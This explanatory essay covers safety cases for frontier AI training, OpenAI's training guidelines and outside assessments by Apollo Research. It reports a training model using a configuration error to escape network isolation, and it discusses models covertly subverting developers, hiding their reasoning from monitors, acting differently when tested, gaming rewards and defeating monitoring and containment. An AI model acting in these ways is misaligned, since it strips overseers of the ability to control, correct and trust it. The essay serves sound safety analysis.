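On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to get around its network isolation and gain limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

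### What a safety case has to assume

A week after that escape, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a more formal way to justify training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The writer of a safety case breaks the conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see where the argument is weak.

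Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 included a separate claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. Any argument based on tests depends on this claim, because a model that could manipulate the tests could also make the other evidence look good.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that an AI safety case can easily be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

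OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. They should also attack their own test environments to find ways out, keep tamper-proof records, and be able to pause a run automatically. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use.

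In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it signed agreements for four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine. All four concern subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. They are the first four premises below, and the fifth concerns containment.

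| Premise | Evidence that can support it | What a developer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Reviews of training data and of how training rewarded the model | The reviewers recognise everything that encourages it |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Evaluations and deliberate attacks | The model behaves the same way outside tests |
| No model has attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records | The monitors would notice an attempt |
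| People could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Tests in which models try to hide their reasoning | Models have no better way of hiding it |
| The model cannot escape its test environment | Attacks by OpenAI's strongest models | No other way out exists |

All five premises rest on measurements or reviews, and nobody has proved any of them. Containment might be the easiest to prove in part, because it concerns ordinary software rather than a network's objective. But the September escape came from a configuration error, so a proof would have to cover the system as engineers configured it.

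OpenAI combines several safeguards so that one can stop harm if another fails. As in ARC's example of three rare conditions, the total risk depends on whether the failures are independent. If one model in 100 is dangerously misaligned, and monitoring and containment each fail one time in 100, all three would happen together one time in a million if they were independent. A misaligned model that could defeat each safeguard half the time would raise that to one in 400. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how well monitoring and containment work against a model that is trying to defeat them.

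During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". When a model goes into wider use, it gains access to more systems, and safety depends more on alignment. This is a concern because alignment is the hardest safeguard to test directly.

Outside assessors could check whether the evidence supports the premises, but OpenAI limits what they can see. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, and that it chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

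OpenAI has since proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of ability. InfoCom reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards. If companies agreed beforehand on what counts as adequate monitoring, an outsider could at least check whether a model met the standard, which nobody can do with a rating of "low".
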